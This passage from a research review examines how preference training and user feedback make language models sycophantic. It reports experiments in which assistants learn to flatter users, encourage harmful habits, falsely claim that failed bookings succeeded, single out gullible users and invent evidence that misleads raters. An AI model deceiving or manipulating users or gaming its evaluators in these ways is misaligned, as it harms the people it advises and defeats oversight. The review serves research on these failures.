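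No single feature changed an answer's probability of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Agreement with the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the strongest features, though an authoritative tone mattered more in some versions of the analysis. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen. GPT-4 judged which answer agreed more with the user, but not whether the user was right, so some of the reward for agreement probably went to answers that agreed with users who were right.

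Sharma and colleagues studied undeserved agreement using 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that sugar makes children hyperactive. For each one, they compared a truthful answer with a persuasive answer that agreed with the user. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the sycophantic answer higher 95% of the time when the truthful one was a bare correction. It usually scored the truthful answer higher when that answer also explained the mistake, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time. The 95% figure may therefore be due as much to the missing explanation as to flattery.

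Crowdworkers also tended to prefer truthful answers with an explanation to sycophantic ones, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. Five people without internet access judged each pair. The researchers made the test deliberately difficult by using a reward model to select each sycophantic answer from 4,096 attempts. Ordinary flattery would be less convincing, but a model under strong training pressure might well produce answers like these.

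Sharma and colleagues then examined how optimising answers against reward models affected three kinds of sycophancy. Feedback sycophancy means praising an argument more when the user says they like it. Answer sycophancy means changing a factual answer to fit the user's guess. Mimicry sycophancy means repeating the user's mistake about who wrote a poem when analysing it. They either picked the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers or measured the model during reinforcement learning.

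| Kind of sycophancy | Picking the best of up to 32 answers | Training Claude 2 | Training an earlier 52-billion-parameter assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Rose | Rose | Rose |
| Answer | Fell | No clear rise | Rose |
| Mimicry | Fell | Rose | No clear trend |

Only feedback sycophancy rose in all three cases. The researchers' online summary of *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* describes the declines in sycophancy under best-of-N selection as surprising, and notes that the model was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began. The reward model rewarded accuracy and other qualities as well as flattery.

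The ordinary reward model selected less sycophantic answers when the researchers put a request for truthful answers before each conversation. In another test, they told a model to be sycophantic about the hardest misconceptions, then used a reward model to pick the best of 4,096 answers. The selected answer was sycophantic about 75% of the time with the ordinary reward model and about 25% of the time with an ideal one that always ranked truthful answers higher.

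### When the user is right

*From Preference Data to Personalization* separates deserved from undeserved agreement by using a language model to judge how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. On a test set of 299 answers, the model's verdicts matched those of most human labellers 92% of the time.

The study covers HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena votes, and Community Alignment, whose annotators came from five countries. For each dataset, the researchers took the share of pairs in which the chosen answer was more agreeable than the rejected one and subtracted the share in which it was less agreeable.

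| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen answer more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Chosen answer less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Difference, all claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Difference, valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Difference, invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| Difference, low stakes | +12.5 | +7.8 | +1.0 |
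| Difference, high stakes | +2.9 | +16.3 | +1.8 |

Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. Much of this advantage came from cases where the user was right, which weakens the claim that raters simply like flattery. In Chatbot Arena, however, the preference for agreement was strongest when users made invalid claims about morality or other people. The woman's belief that her sister was entirely to blame could be such a claim.

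### Confidence

Agreement is only one of the qualities that can raise a rating. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked one group of crowdworkers to score answers from 1 to 5 and another to mark ten kinds of error in the same answers. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most. Factual errors lowered it much less, perhaps because a false statement takes work to check, while a refusal is obvious.

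Hosking and colleagues then instructed models to answer either cautiously or "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", and checked a sample of the answers for errors. Crowdworkers missed more factual errors in the assertive answers. They also thought the cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. Crowdworkers could therefore have rated an assistant as less accurate when it became more cautious, even if it made fewer errors.

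Across all the answers, assertiveness correlated with overall quality scores at 0.68. This doesn't show that assertiveness caused the high scores, because people may perceive a good answer as more assertive. But general impressions clearly affected specific judgements. When crowdworkers saw an answer from a different prompt, they rated it less factual as well as less relevant, although its facts had not changed. Therapy clients may likewise answer every question about a therapist from one overall impression.

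Raters reward confidence in some datasets and penalize it in others, so a developer who combines them trains on contradictory preferences. Movva and colleagues used a neural network to discover features in seven datasets, rather than choosing them in advance, and then estimated each feature's effect with answer length held constant. In HH-RLHF, expressing uncertainty or deflecting the question lowered an answer's win rate by 14 percentage points. Giving a definitive answer raised the win rate by 8 points on Reddit but lowered it by 8 in PRISM, where many conversations concerned controversial subjects such as abortion.

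### Length and formatting

In *Does style matter?* (2024), Chatbot Arena's operators, then known as LMSYS, measured the effect of style by adding it to the regression that ranks models. The regression has a coefficient for each model's strength and others for length, lists, headers and bold text. The length feature is the difference between two answers' lengths divided by their sum, so 20 extra words matter more in a short answer than in a long one.

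The coefficient was 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If the features were measured in standard deviations, as is common in such regressions, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival would win 56% of votes between equally strong models. The coefficient for lists rose to 0.111 when length was left out of the regression, probably because long answers contain more lists.

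These effects were large enough to reorder the leaderboard. With style held constant, GPT-4o mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. The top model stayed first. The adjustment therefore mattered most where models had similar scores, as successive versions of one assistant often do.

Movva and colleagues found that formatting had a much larger effect in their Arena data. Answers with headings, lists and bold text had a win rate 19 points higher at the same length. They combined these elements into one feature and left out questions with objectively correct answers, such as those on mathematics and code. They also did not adjust for which model wrote each answer. If stronger models use more formatting, some of the 19 points may reflect better content.

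AI judges also favour longer answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) fits a regression to an AI judge's choices, then uses it to predict what the judge would have chosen if both answers had been equally long. This adjustment raised the correlation between the judge's ranking of models and Chatbot Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98. The judge had apparently favoured length more than people did, so replacing human raters with a model could have made this bias worse.

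### Paid raters and users

Most of these studies treat raters as interchangeable, but a rater paid to compare answers to a stranger's question has no stake in the problem. Sharma and colleagues expected their crowdworkers to judge more reliably because none of them was the user who held the misconception.

The same distance makes paid raters rely more on appearances. They may not know the subject, and they cannot ask the woman whether she wants distance from her sister. They can therefore mistake a confident tone, tidy formatting or a long list of suggestions for quality. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) also warns that shared working conditions could shift many raters' judgements in the same direction. If a whole team grows tired and starts choosing the easier answer, its members will still agree with one another, so the usual check for agreement won't reveal the problem.

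Users know their own circumstances and can recognise advice that ignores them. But they are judging answers based on their own account, often while upset, and because they choose whether to rate, the ratings also have selection bias. Shapira and colleagues describe self-agreement, in which raters prefer an answer because it matches their own beliefs. Since users always share their own mistaken beliefs and strangers may not, Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training on people's ratings of answers to their own prompts produces more sycophantic assistants than training on strangers' ratings.

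Comparing the datasets gives this conjecture some support. Arena voters, who write their own prompts, favoured agreement with invalid moral or interpersonal claims by 23.4 points, while HH-RLHF's crowdworkers favoured it by 3.4. As the stakes rose, the preference for agreement grew among Arena voters and shrank among the crowdworkers. Over all claims, however, the crowdworkers favoured agreement slightly more than Arena voters did. The datasets also differ in their prompts and in the models that wrote the answers, so the type of rater may not explain these differences. A fair test would have users and strangers judge the same pairs of answers to the users' prompts.

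Arena voters also differ from typical users. Many come to compare models, and a person testing two chatbots with an invented dilemma has less at stake than someone facing a real one, such as whether to phone a sister. A thumbs-up in a private conversation could be more biased than an Arena vote, especially because the user sees only one answer.

### How much preference training adds

In theory, training can amplify even the small preference for agreement that Sharma and colleagues found. Under the idealised RLHF formula, if raters prefer answers with a certain feature in 56% of comparisons, training at a strength of β = 5 would increase the share of an assistant's answers with that feature from 50% to 77%.

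However, agreement can win most comparisons and still become less common after light training. Shapira and colleagues proved that, under weak training pressure, the direction of the change depends on the average log-odds that raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one. Suppose one agreeing answer beats each of nine mediocre corrections 55% of the time but loses to an excellent tenth correction 90% of the time. It wins nine of the ten comparisons and slightly more than half of all votes. But each win contributes only about 0.2 to the sum of the log-odds, while the loss contributes −2.2, so the total is about −0.4. Light training therefore reduces agreement, because the raters' strong preference for the excellent correction outweighs their mild preferences for the agreeing answer.

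*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models, OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3, after each stage of training. Three sycophancy benchmarks measured whether a model abandoned correct answers under pressure, echoed the user's opinions, and flattered users who asked for advice. Preference training raised sycophancy in four of the nine model-benchmark combinations, by an average of 4.2 percentage points, lowered it in four others, and left one unchanged. The average change across all nine was close to zero.

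Most of the sycophancy appeared before the models were trained on preference data. On the advice benchmark, the three models scored between 41% and 53% after pretraining, and between 75% and 84% after fine-tuning on example answers. The largest later increase came from reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, which uses no raters. During that stage, OLMo 3's score for echoing opinions rose from 82% to 94%.

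This is good evidence against blaming raters for most of the sycophancy in these models, and it fits the earlier observation that Anthropic's model was sycophantic before reinforcement learning. It is weaker evidence about commercial assistants. The three models have only 3 to 8 billion parameters, and their preference training used methods that learn directly from recorded pairs. None was trained with thousands of steps of reinforcement learning toward predicted hearts from live users. However, Shapira and colleagues found that a model was more sycophantic after reinforcement learning against a reward model than before it.

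AI judges can introduce the same bias through their instructions. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Claude Opus wrote grading criteria for 20 desirable values that the researchers expected to encourage sycophancy. The criteria for supportiveness rewarded answers that "validate" the user's views. After 1,000 training steps, a small Llama model agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases when the judge emphasised these values and 36.9% when it favoured their opposites. The difference was modest, but it grew throughout training and was in the same direction for all 20 values. Twenty values chosen at random had no consistent effect.

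### Reasonable preferences for warmth and length

Some of what these studies call bias may be good judgement. An answer can be longer because it explains its reasoning, and LMSYS acknowledges that its adjustment for length may also remove credit for real quality. Arena's *Sentiment Control*, which extends the adjustment to emotional tone, raises the same concern about positive answers. Hosking and colleagues found that answers in more complex language contained fewer factual errors, so a rater who used complexity as a rough guide to accuracy would have been right more often than not.

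A preference is clearly a bias when it makes raters wrong about something they are trying to judge. The crowdworkers who overlooked errors in assertive answers, for example, had been asked to find factual errors. But if someone prefers bullet points because they find a list easier to read, the list serves them better, and correcting for that preference would make the ranking less useful to them.

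Warmth is harder to classify because it often comes with agreement. Anderson and colleagues distinguish empathic support from endorsement. An assistant can tell the woman that the quarrel sounds painful without telling her that her sister crossed a line. A rater who prefers the warm answer may want only the sympathy, but if every sympathetic answer in the dataset also takes the user's side, the reward model can't learn to distinguish sympathy from agreement. Developers would need pairs of warm answers in which one agrees with the user and the other disagrees.

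Preference data can produce a sycophantic assistant even when raters always choose the correct answer. Suppose a dataset has 100 pairs of answers, each with one answer that agrees with the user and one that disagrees, and the user is right in 90 of them. A reward model that scored only agreement would predict the raters' choice in those 90 pairs. Training an assistant against that model would teach it to agree with the 10 mistaken users too.

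## Training experiments with simulated users and misled raters

Training can push an assistant toward answers that appear nowhere in the preference data, so researchers study the effects of flawed ratings by training a model on them. They then compare the ratings with a better measure, such as whether an answer is correct or a purchase turned out well. In many of these experiments, a second language model plays the user and gives the ratings, which costs little and spares real people from advice that could harm them.

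### Training on simulated users' reactions

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024) tested what an assistant learns when it is trained on users' reactions instead of paid annotators' choices. They designed four settings in which the assistant could earn a high rating without helping the user.

| Setting | Situation | What the assistant learned to do |
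|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | The user wants to give in to a harmful habit, such as gambling | Encourage the habit and leave out its consequences |
| Booking | The booking tool fails, but the user can't see the error | Claim that the booking succeeded, or talk the user out of it |
| Advice on actions | The user is unsure whether to try something risky, such as smoking | Play down the risks, so that more users went ahead |
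| Political questions | The user's question reveals a political opinion | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The assistant was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. The same model played the user in three of the settings and rated each reply from 1 to 10. GPT-4o-mini took this role in the advice setting because Llama's behaviour there was not realistic enough.

The training method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), suits thumbs-up data because it needs only a good or bad label for each answer. In each round, the assistant talked to simulated users. The researchers labelled the highest-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. KTO then made replies like those in the first group more likely and replies like those in the second group less likely, and the next round began with the updated assistant.

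Before this training, the model behaved well almost everywhere, apart from some of its advice on actions. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on. Higher ratings for chance variations in the model's replies were enough to produce this behaviour, without any instruction to deceive. Google's Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, developed the same problems.

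The researchers built the flawed ratings into the experiment, so it can't measure how often real users would reward such replies. The booking tool failed every time, for example, and users who took the risky action then had a good experience, which Williams and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. The experiment does show that if harmful replies earn higher ratings, a simple training method can teach a model to produce them, even if the model has already had safety training.

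### A small minority of susceptible users

Few people would praise a therapist for encouraging them to gamble, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy setting with two kinds of user. Background notes described some users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the rest as independent. Only the gullible or dependent users rewarded such encouragement.

Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the assistant learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice. An assistant that can tell the two groups apart can exploit the 2% without lowering its ratings from other users. Training only on extreme ratings can also give a small group a large influence. If the 2% gave the highest ratings, their conversations would make up about a third of the top-rated sixteenth of all conversations.

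The assistant could also learn to identify susceptible users from clues unrelated to gullibility. In a follow-up where half the users were susceptible, the notes mentioned red belongings for susceptible users and blue ones for the others. The assistant learned to use the colours, and learned the harmful behaviour faster than before. In another version, both groups opened with identical messages, so the assistant could tell them apart only by their later replies. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of conversations with the others.

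This is a particular risk of training on users' own ratings. A model usually knows nothing about the paid annotator who will judge its answer, so it can exploit only weaknesses that many annotators share. But a user's messages, and any memory of earlier chats, contain clues about that user.

Such narrow harm is also easy to miss. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, the harmful models often scored about the same as the original model. The one trained with 2% susceptible users showed no difference on these tests, and its average user rating had gone up.

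### Remedies that left the rating unchanged

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data. The examples did little to reduce harm in therapy conversations, even when they made up three quarters of the data. But they improved scores on standard tests, so the assistant looked safer than it was.

They also used another language model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, the assistant stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and learned to discourage users from booking instead, which the filter detected less reliably. In therapy talk, the filter removed most of the clearly harmful examples, but the assistant still learned harmful behaviour from borderline ones. Filtering removes only the conversations that the filter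 recognises as harmful, so training still rewards harmful behaviour that it misses.

Reading the assistant's reasoning was also an unreliable safeguard. When the researchers had the trained assistant reason before replying, it almost always justified harmful encouragement as for the user's own good.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes telling the model during training how suggestible each rater is. Developers would then run the finished model with a label for a rater who is not suggestible at all. The test task was checking one-digit additions, which is very different from giving personal advice because the right answer is never in doubt.

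### Ratings given before the consequences

The false booking confirmation earned a good rating because the user gave it before discovering the truth. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that this problem affects advice in general. Someone who rates advice immediately has to predict how it will turn out, and the assistant has just influenced that prediction. The assistant can therefore earn a higher rating by giving better advice or by raising the user's expectations.

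Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution and would value one at $1,800. Television A has 8K and costs $1,400. Television B has only 4K and costs $1,000, but would be worth $700 to her. An honest adviser says that only A meets her requirement, while a dishonest one says that both do and that B is cheaper.

| | Honest advice | False assurance |
|---|---|---|
| She buys | A, for $1,400 | B, for $1,000 |
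| Gain she expects when she rates at once | $400 | $800 |
| Gain she has after delivery | $400 | −$300 |

If each $400 of gain adds one point to the score in the Bradley-Terry formula, the false assurance leads by 1 point before delivery and wins 73% of comparisons. After delivery, the honest advice leads by 1.75 points and wins 85%, though the shopper is equally sincere both times. If the assistant originally gave the false assurance 10% of the time, then under the idealised RLHF formula with β = 2, training on the immediate ratings would raise this share to 45%, while training on the later ratings would lower it to 0.3%.

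Liang and colleagues also derived how much later feedback can still miss. They assume that benefits arrive in steps, that each step counts γ times as much as the one before, and that the benefit of a single step always lies between a minimum and a maximum. If a rater has seen the outcome up to step *N*, everything still to come can change the difference between two outcomes by at most

γ^(*N*+1) × (maximum − minimum) / (1 − γ)

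With γ = 0.9 and a range of 1, this limit is 9 at *N* = 0, about 1.1 at *N* = 20 and 0.05 at *N* = 50. If a rater who chooses according to the Bradley-Terry formula sees enough of the outcome, their choices will therefore be arbitrarily close to those of someone who has seen all of it. But when γ is 0.99, distant effects matter almost as much as near ones, and the limit at *N* = 50 is still about 60. The result also assumes that the rater values the observed outcome correctly.

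### Simulating the consequences

A company could survey its customers later, but waiting for real consequences slows training. RLHS (Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation) uses a language model to simulate the consequences instead. After the conversation, a simulated customer decides what to buy, learns how the purchase turned out, and only then rates the adviser. The outcome must not depend on what the adviser claimed, so although the simulation may still contain mistakes, the adviser can't earn a better rating by causing them.

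In the main experiment, an adviser answered questions about three products whose prices and features it could see. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer and supplied 10,000 comparisons for training. Liang and colleagues scored the true benefit as 0 if the customer bought nothing and −1 if they bought a product without the required feature. For a suitable product, the score was the lowest price among suitable products divided by the price paid. The shopper in the example would score 1 with television A and −1 with B.

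After reinforcement learning on immediate feedback, Llama-2-7B received an average satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1. The average true benefit to customers was −0.71, so they would have done better to buy nothing. When customers learned whether their purchase met the requirement before rating the model, the average rating fell to 0.41 but the benefit rose to 0.18. The benefit was still 0.12 when the small adviser model simulated the outcomes itself. Liang and colleagues found the same pattern for restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses.

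Feedback given in hindsight can correct only the mistakes that users later discover. In one failed case, the trained adviser recommended a $950 dishwasher as the only suitable model, although a $770 one also met the requirement. The customer had no reason to complain because they received what they had asked for.

The researchers then tested two advisers on 200 people recruited online. Each person played a shopper with an assigned requirement, chose questions from a short menu and read the adviser's pre-generated answers. They rated the adviser once before and once after learning whether the product was suitable.

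| | Adviser trained on immediate feedback | Adviser trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

An A/B test based on immediate ratings would have found no difference between the advisers. The later ratings differed by 1.06 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.7 to 1.4. The first adviser had trained only with simulated customers, but it also misled real people. However, the participants were not spending their own money and couldn't look up the products elsewhere, both of which would make a false claim easier to believe.

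### Raters who can't check the answer

Some answers are already right or wrong when the rater reads them, but the rater may struggle to tell which. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training makes wrong answers harder to detect. Their models either answered questions about long passages, with an argument for each answer, or wrote short programs. The 35 experienced readers who judged the answers had three minutes per question. The 10 computing students who judged the programs had ten minutes per program and could run tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements and did not know which model they were judging.

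For the reading questions, one reward model was trained on Chatbot Arena votes and another on human judgements from the same task. For programming, the model was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests, because the students mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own. In all three cases, raters approved more answers after training, but correctness hardly improved.

| Training | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
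|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Reading, task judgements | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Each reading question had only two possible answers, so an error rate of 58.5% is worse than chance. The trained models invented more convincing evidence for wrong answers. They also wrote tangled programs that passed the students' own tests but failed others. Raters spent about as much time as before, or slightly more. Training on true correctness instead improved correctness, and the wrong answers misled raters far less often.

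A later critique, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, gives good reason to doubt that ordinary RLHF would have the same effect. It was written by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, the last of whom had also co-led the study of simulated users. They examined the training code and found that it cut the passages, which averaged about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), to 482. The model therefore seldom had the information it needed to answer, and the reward models were never given the passage at all, so a persuasive bluff was often the best strategy available.

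Chandna and colleagues repeated the Arena version with full passages, a newer model and reasoning before each answer, and correctness rose along with the reward. They did not repeat the other two versions or test how well people could spot errors. They also found shortened problem descriptions in the programming task, but said they would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of that result. Wen's team replied that shortening texts is common in practice, and that real raters don't have time to check long documents either.

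The raters did make mistakes, so these particular models misled people. The critique weakens the claim that standard training produces such models when the correct answer can be found. The critique may matter less for personal advice, because an assistant that has heard only one side of a family quarrel lacks much of the relevant information, and so does the person or model judging its reply.

### Training on real people's ratings

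In a newer experiment with human raters, *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of Llama 3.1 8B on ratings that 1,500 people had given for the PRISM dataset in 2023. One version learned from everyone's ratings together, and the other also adapted to each person's own. Two years after giving their ratings, 530 of those people talked to both versions and the original model without knowing which was which.

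People rated the new models 4.3 and 5.8 points higher than the original on a 100-point scale. An AI grader using scales from 1 to 10 also scored the new models higher for sycophancy (by 0.50), friend-like behaviour (0.63) and specificity (0.46). With the other traits and length held equal, people's ratings were 4.9 points higher for each extra point of specificity, 2.3 for sycophancy and 1.1 for friend-like behaviour. Multiplying these figures by the change in each trait attributes roughly 2.2 points of the improvement in ratings to specificity, 1.1 to sycophancy and 0.7 to friend-like behaviour.

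These are associations, but they suggest that the models learned something useful from real ratings, along with some flattery. The change was also far milder than in Williams and colleagues' experiment. Kirk and colleagues trained on a fixed set of old ratings, whereas Williams and colleagues collected new ratings after every round and chose situations that rewarded harm. Kirk and colleagues didn't measure how participants fared after the conversations.

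### Are simulated users easier to please?

One possible criticism of these experiments is that a language model playing a user may accept almost anything. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people, all playing airline or shop customers and dealing with the same AI agent. The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with human customers and up to 77.8% with simulated ones, which were more cooperative and gave more of the necessary information at the start. When GPT-5.1 rated the human customers' conversations, its overall scores were higher than the customers' own by 18% of the scale.

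The critics are therefore right that simulated users are generous, but the important question for training is whether they favour bad answers more than people do. Kirk and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4o play each of their participants. An extra point of sycophancy raised the odds of ranking first by about 18%, with no significant difference between real and simulated users. The simulated users gave less credit than people did for acting like a friend.

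Another simulator may even have rewarded flattery less than real users do. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) took real chatbot conversations and compared each user's next message with a simulated one. One GPT simulator reacted far less than real users did to whether the assistant had challenged or endorsed the user's opinion, and it objected mostly when the assistant was factually wrong. Three other simulators behaved more like people, so results with one may not hold for another. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) also reports that the choice of simulator affects how well the trained assistant works with people.

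None of this shows that Williams and colleagues' susceptible users are realistic, because the researchers instructed those users to reward harm. But the researchers' argument requires only that a few such people exist.

Simulated users are much worse at reproducing a particular person's preferences than a group's. Kirk and colleagues' simulated users ranked the models in the same overall order as the participants did, but picked the same favourite as the person they were imitating only 32% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. People's own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time. The simulated users also ranked the first model they saw first in 45% of trials, and the last model they saw first in only 7%.

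In conversations with real people, a sycophantic message from either side tended to make the other side's next message more sycophantic, but when a simulated user became more sycophantic, the assistant became less so. An experiment with simulated users could therefore miss flattery that builds up over a long conversation.

Training user simulators may bring their ratings closer to people's. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), specially trained simulators' ratings tracked people's ratings better than did the ratings of ordinary models told to play a user. The test covered 909 conversations about mathematics tutoring and writing documents, not personal advice.

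### What changes with real users

Williams and colleagues' simulated conversations ended before the traveller left home. A real traveller who arrives at a hotel without a reservation will complain, stop using the assistant or give its next answer a thumbs-down. Deployment should therefore discourage lies that users soon discover more than lies they never discover. The woman who quarrelled with her sister, for example, may never connect the silence with the assistant's reply.

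The other rewards companies use in training, and the tests they run before release, should limit the extreme behaviour seen in the simulations. But companies can also repeat the cycle of release, rating and retraining many times, with far more users and more information about each one. Chandna and colleagues, who doubt the evidence about paid annotators, accept that training on user feedback has already produced misleading behaviour in deployed systems. The sycophantic GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 had passed the company's own tests.

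## One-session experiments: liking an assistant's advice and being served by it

Researchers have also run experiments with real people to test whether the advice they rate highly serves them well. In most of these experiments, each person talks to an assistant for a few minutes, then rates the assistant or its advice, or says what they intend to do, such as apologise to a friend. A few studies also record behaviour, such as how much money the person gives away. Ratings, intentions and behaviour can change independently, so a finding about ratings may not hold for what people do.

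### How often assistants side with users

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) first measured how often 11 models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama, approved of users' actions. It used three sets of prompts: 3,027 requests for personal advice, 6,560 statements describing harmful or dishonest actions, and 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong.

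For the advice requests, GPT-4o labelled each reply as explicitly approving of the user's action, explicitly disapproving, or neither. The endorsement rate, which is the share of approving replies among those that took a clear side, was 39% for people (popular Reddit comments and advice columnists) and averaged 87% for the models. On the Reddit posts, the models sided with the author 51% of the time, compared with 0% for the forum. They endorsed 47% of the harmful actions, which had no human comparison.

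The paper summarises these results as AI affirming users "49% more often than humans", which Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reported as "49 percent more likely". The figure is a difference in percentage points. According to Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*, it combines the advice requests and the Reddit posts, where the gaps were 48 and 51 points. On the advice requests, the models endorsed users 2.2 times as often as people did, or about 120% more often. No ratio can be calculated for the Reddit posts, because the human rate was zero.

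That zero follows from how the researchers selected the posts, so it makes people look stricter than they are in general. The 39% also leaves out the replies that took no clear side, which were most of them. An earlier version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), lists the counts for each model. With those replies included, people explicitly approved in 12% of their answers and the models in 11% to 40%. Most models still approved more often than people did, but two of the 11 approved about as often.

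Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) point out in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* that Reddit users may also be unusually argumentative. Their own experiment found the gap without relying on Reddit. Human advisers and an AI gave advice on the same decision through the same kind of chat. The AI explicitly or implicitly approved of the advice seeker's plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers.

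### Approval, disapproval and willingness to apologise

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined being the person who wrote one of four Reddit posts, again chosen because the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with GPT-4o over eight turns. The researchers had instructed one version of the model to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite. Both versions were polite and empathic.

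The table shows how much higher or lower people answered after an approving reply than after a disapproving one. The scales ran from 1 to 7, except for trust, which ran from 0 to 7. The figures for imagined conflicts come from the first of the two experiments that used such conflicts.

| Measure | Kind | Imagined conflict | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the replies | Rating | +0.64 | +0.46 |
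| Trust in the assistant's competence | Rating | +0.47 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the assistant's integrity | Rating | +0.61 | +0.45 |
| Would use it again for similar questions | Intention | +0.83 | +0.61 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | Intention | −1.34 | −0.49 |
| Feeling in the right | Belief about oneself | +2.07 | +1.03 |

A company comparing the two versions by rated quality, trust or wish to return would have chosen the approving one every time. Raters in the preference datasets also tended to favour agreement. Judging from the confidence intervals, approval in the real conflicts raised rated quality by about 0.3 standard deviations and the feeling of being in the right by about 0.6, and lowered willingness to repair by about 0.3.

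Participants also wrote a message to the other person in the imagined conflict, which was the closest the experiment came to measuring behaviour. In these messages, 75% of those who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an approving one. But nobody sent the messages, and participants had been asked to explain in them why they were in the right or in the wrong.

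Ratings also did not track how much a reply influenced people. In the second experiment with imagined conflicts, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. People rated the same text 0.64 points higher for quality when they believed a person had written it, but the label made no significant difference to how far the reply changed their view of the conflict.

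Less willingness to apologise is not always a bad result. In the imagined conflicts, outsiders had at least judged the author to be at fault. In the real ones, nobody had heard the other side, and the researchers had asked for ambiguous disputes, so some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. A better reason for concern is that the approving version suggested considering the other person's point of view in fewer than 10% of its replies, far less often than the disapproving version did. A user may need to hear that point of view even if they were right.

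### Comparisons with an ordinary assistant or no assistant

None of these experiments had a neutral version or a group that received no advice, so the higher ratings could mean that people enjoy approval, dislike disapproval, or both. The results also can't show whether the approving version made people less willing to apologise than they were before the chat. When the researchers gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 the same conversations without special instructions, both approved about as often as the approving version did. That version was therefore realistic, but the disapproving one was much harsher than the assistants people normally use.

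*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared an ordinary assistant with two sycophantic versions and an "objective" one. Participants were less satisfied with the objective version than with the ordinary one (3.76 against 4.41) and trusted it less (3.73 against 4.26). Their ratings of the ordinary and sycophantic versions did not differ significantly. Much of the advantage that Cheng and colleagues found for sycophantic assistants may therefore come from participants marking down disapproving ones.

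In a larger experiment, people liked extra flattery less. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give a stranger. Participants first indicated which way they were leaning, then chatted with an ordinary assistant, a more sycophantic one, or neither, before making their final choice. The experiment measured what people did, with incentives attached to their choices.

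The ordinary assistant was sycophantic in its wording and offered 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet it brought the choices of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together than no chat did. It also improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations in tasks with a correct answer. Apparently, even one-sided advice contained enough information people had not considered to have these effects. The more sycophantic version moderated choices less, but it did not leave people further apart than no chat did. In a survey of 249 researchers, 82% had predicted that AI advice would drive choices apart.

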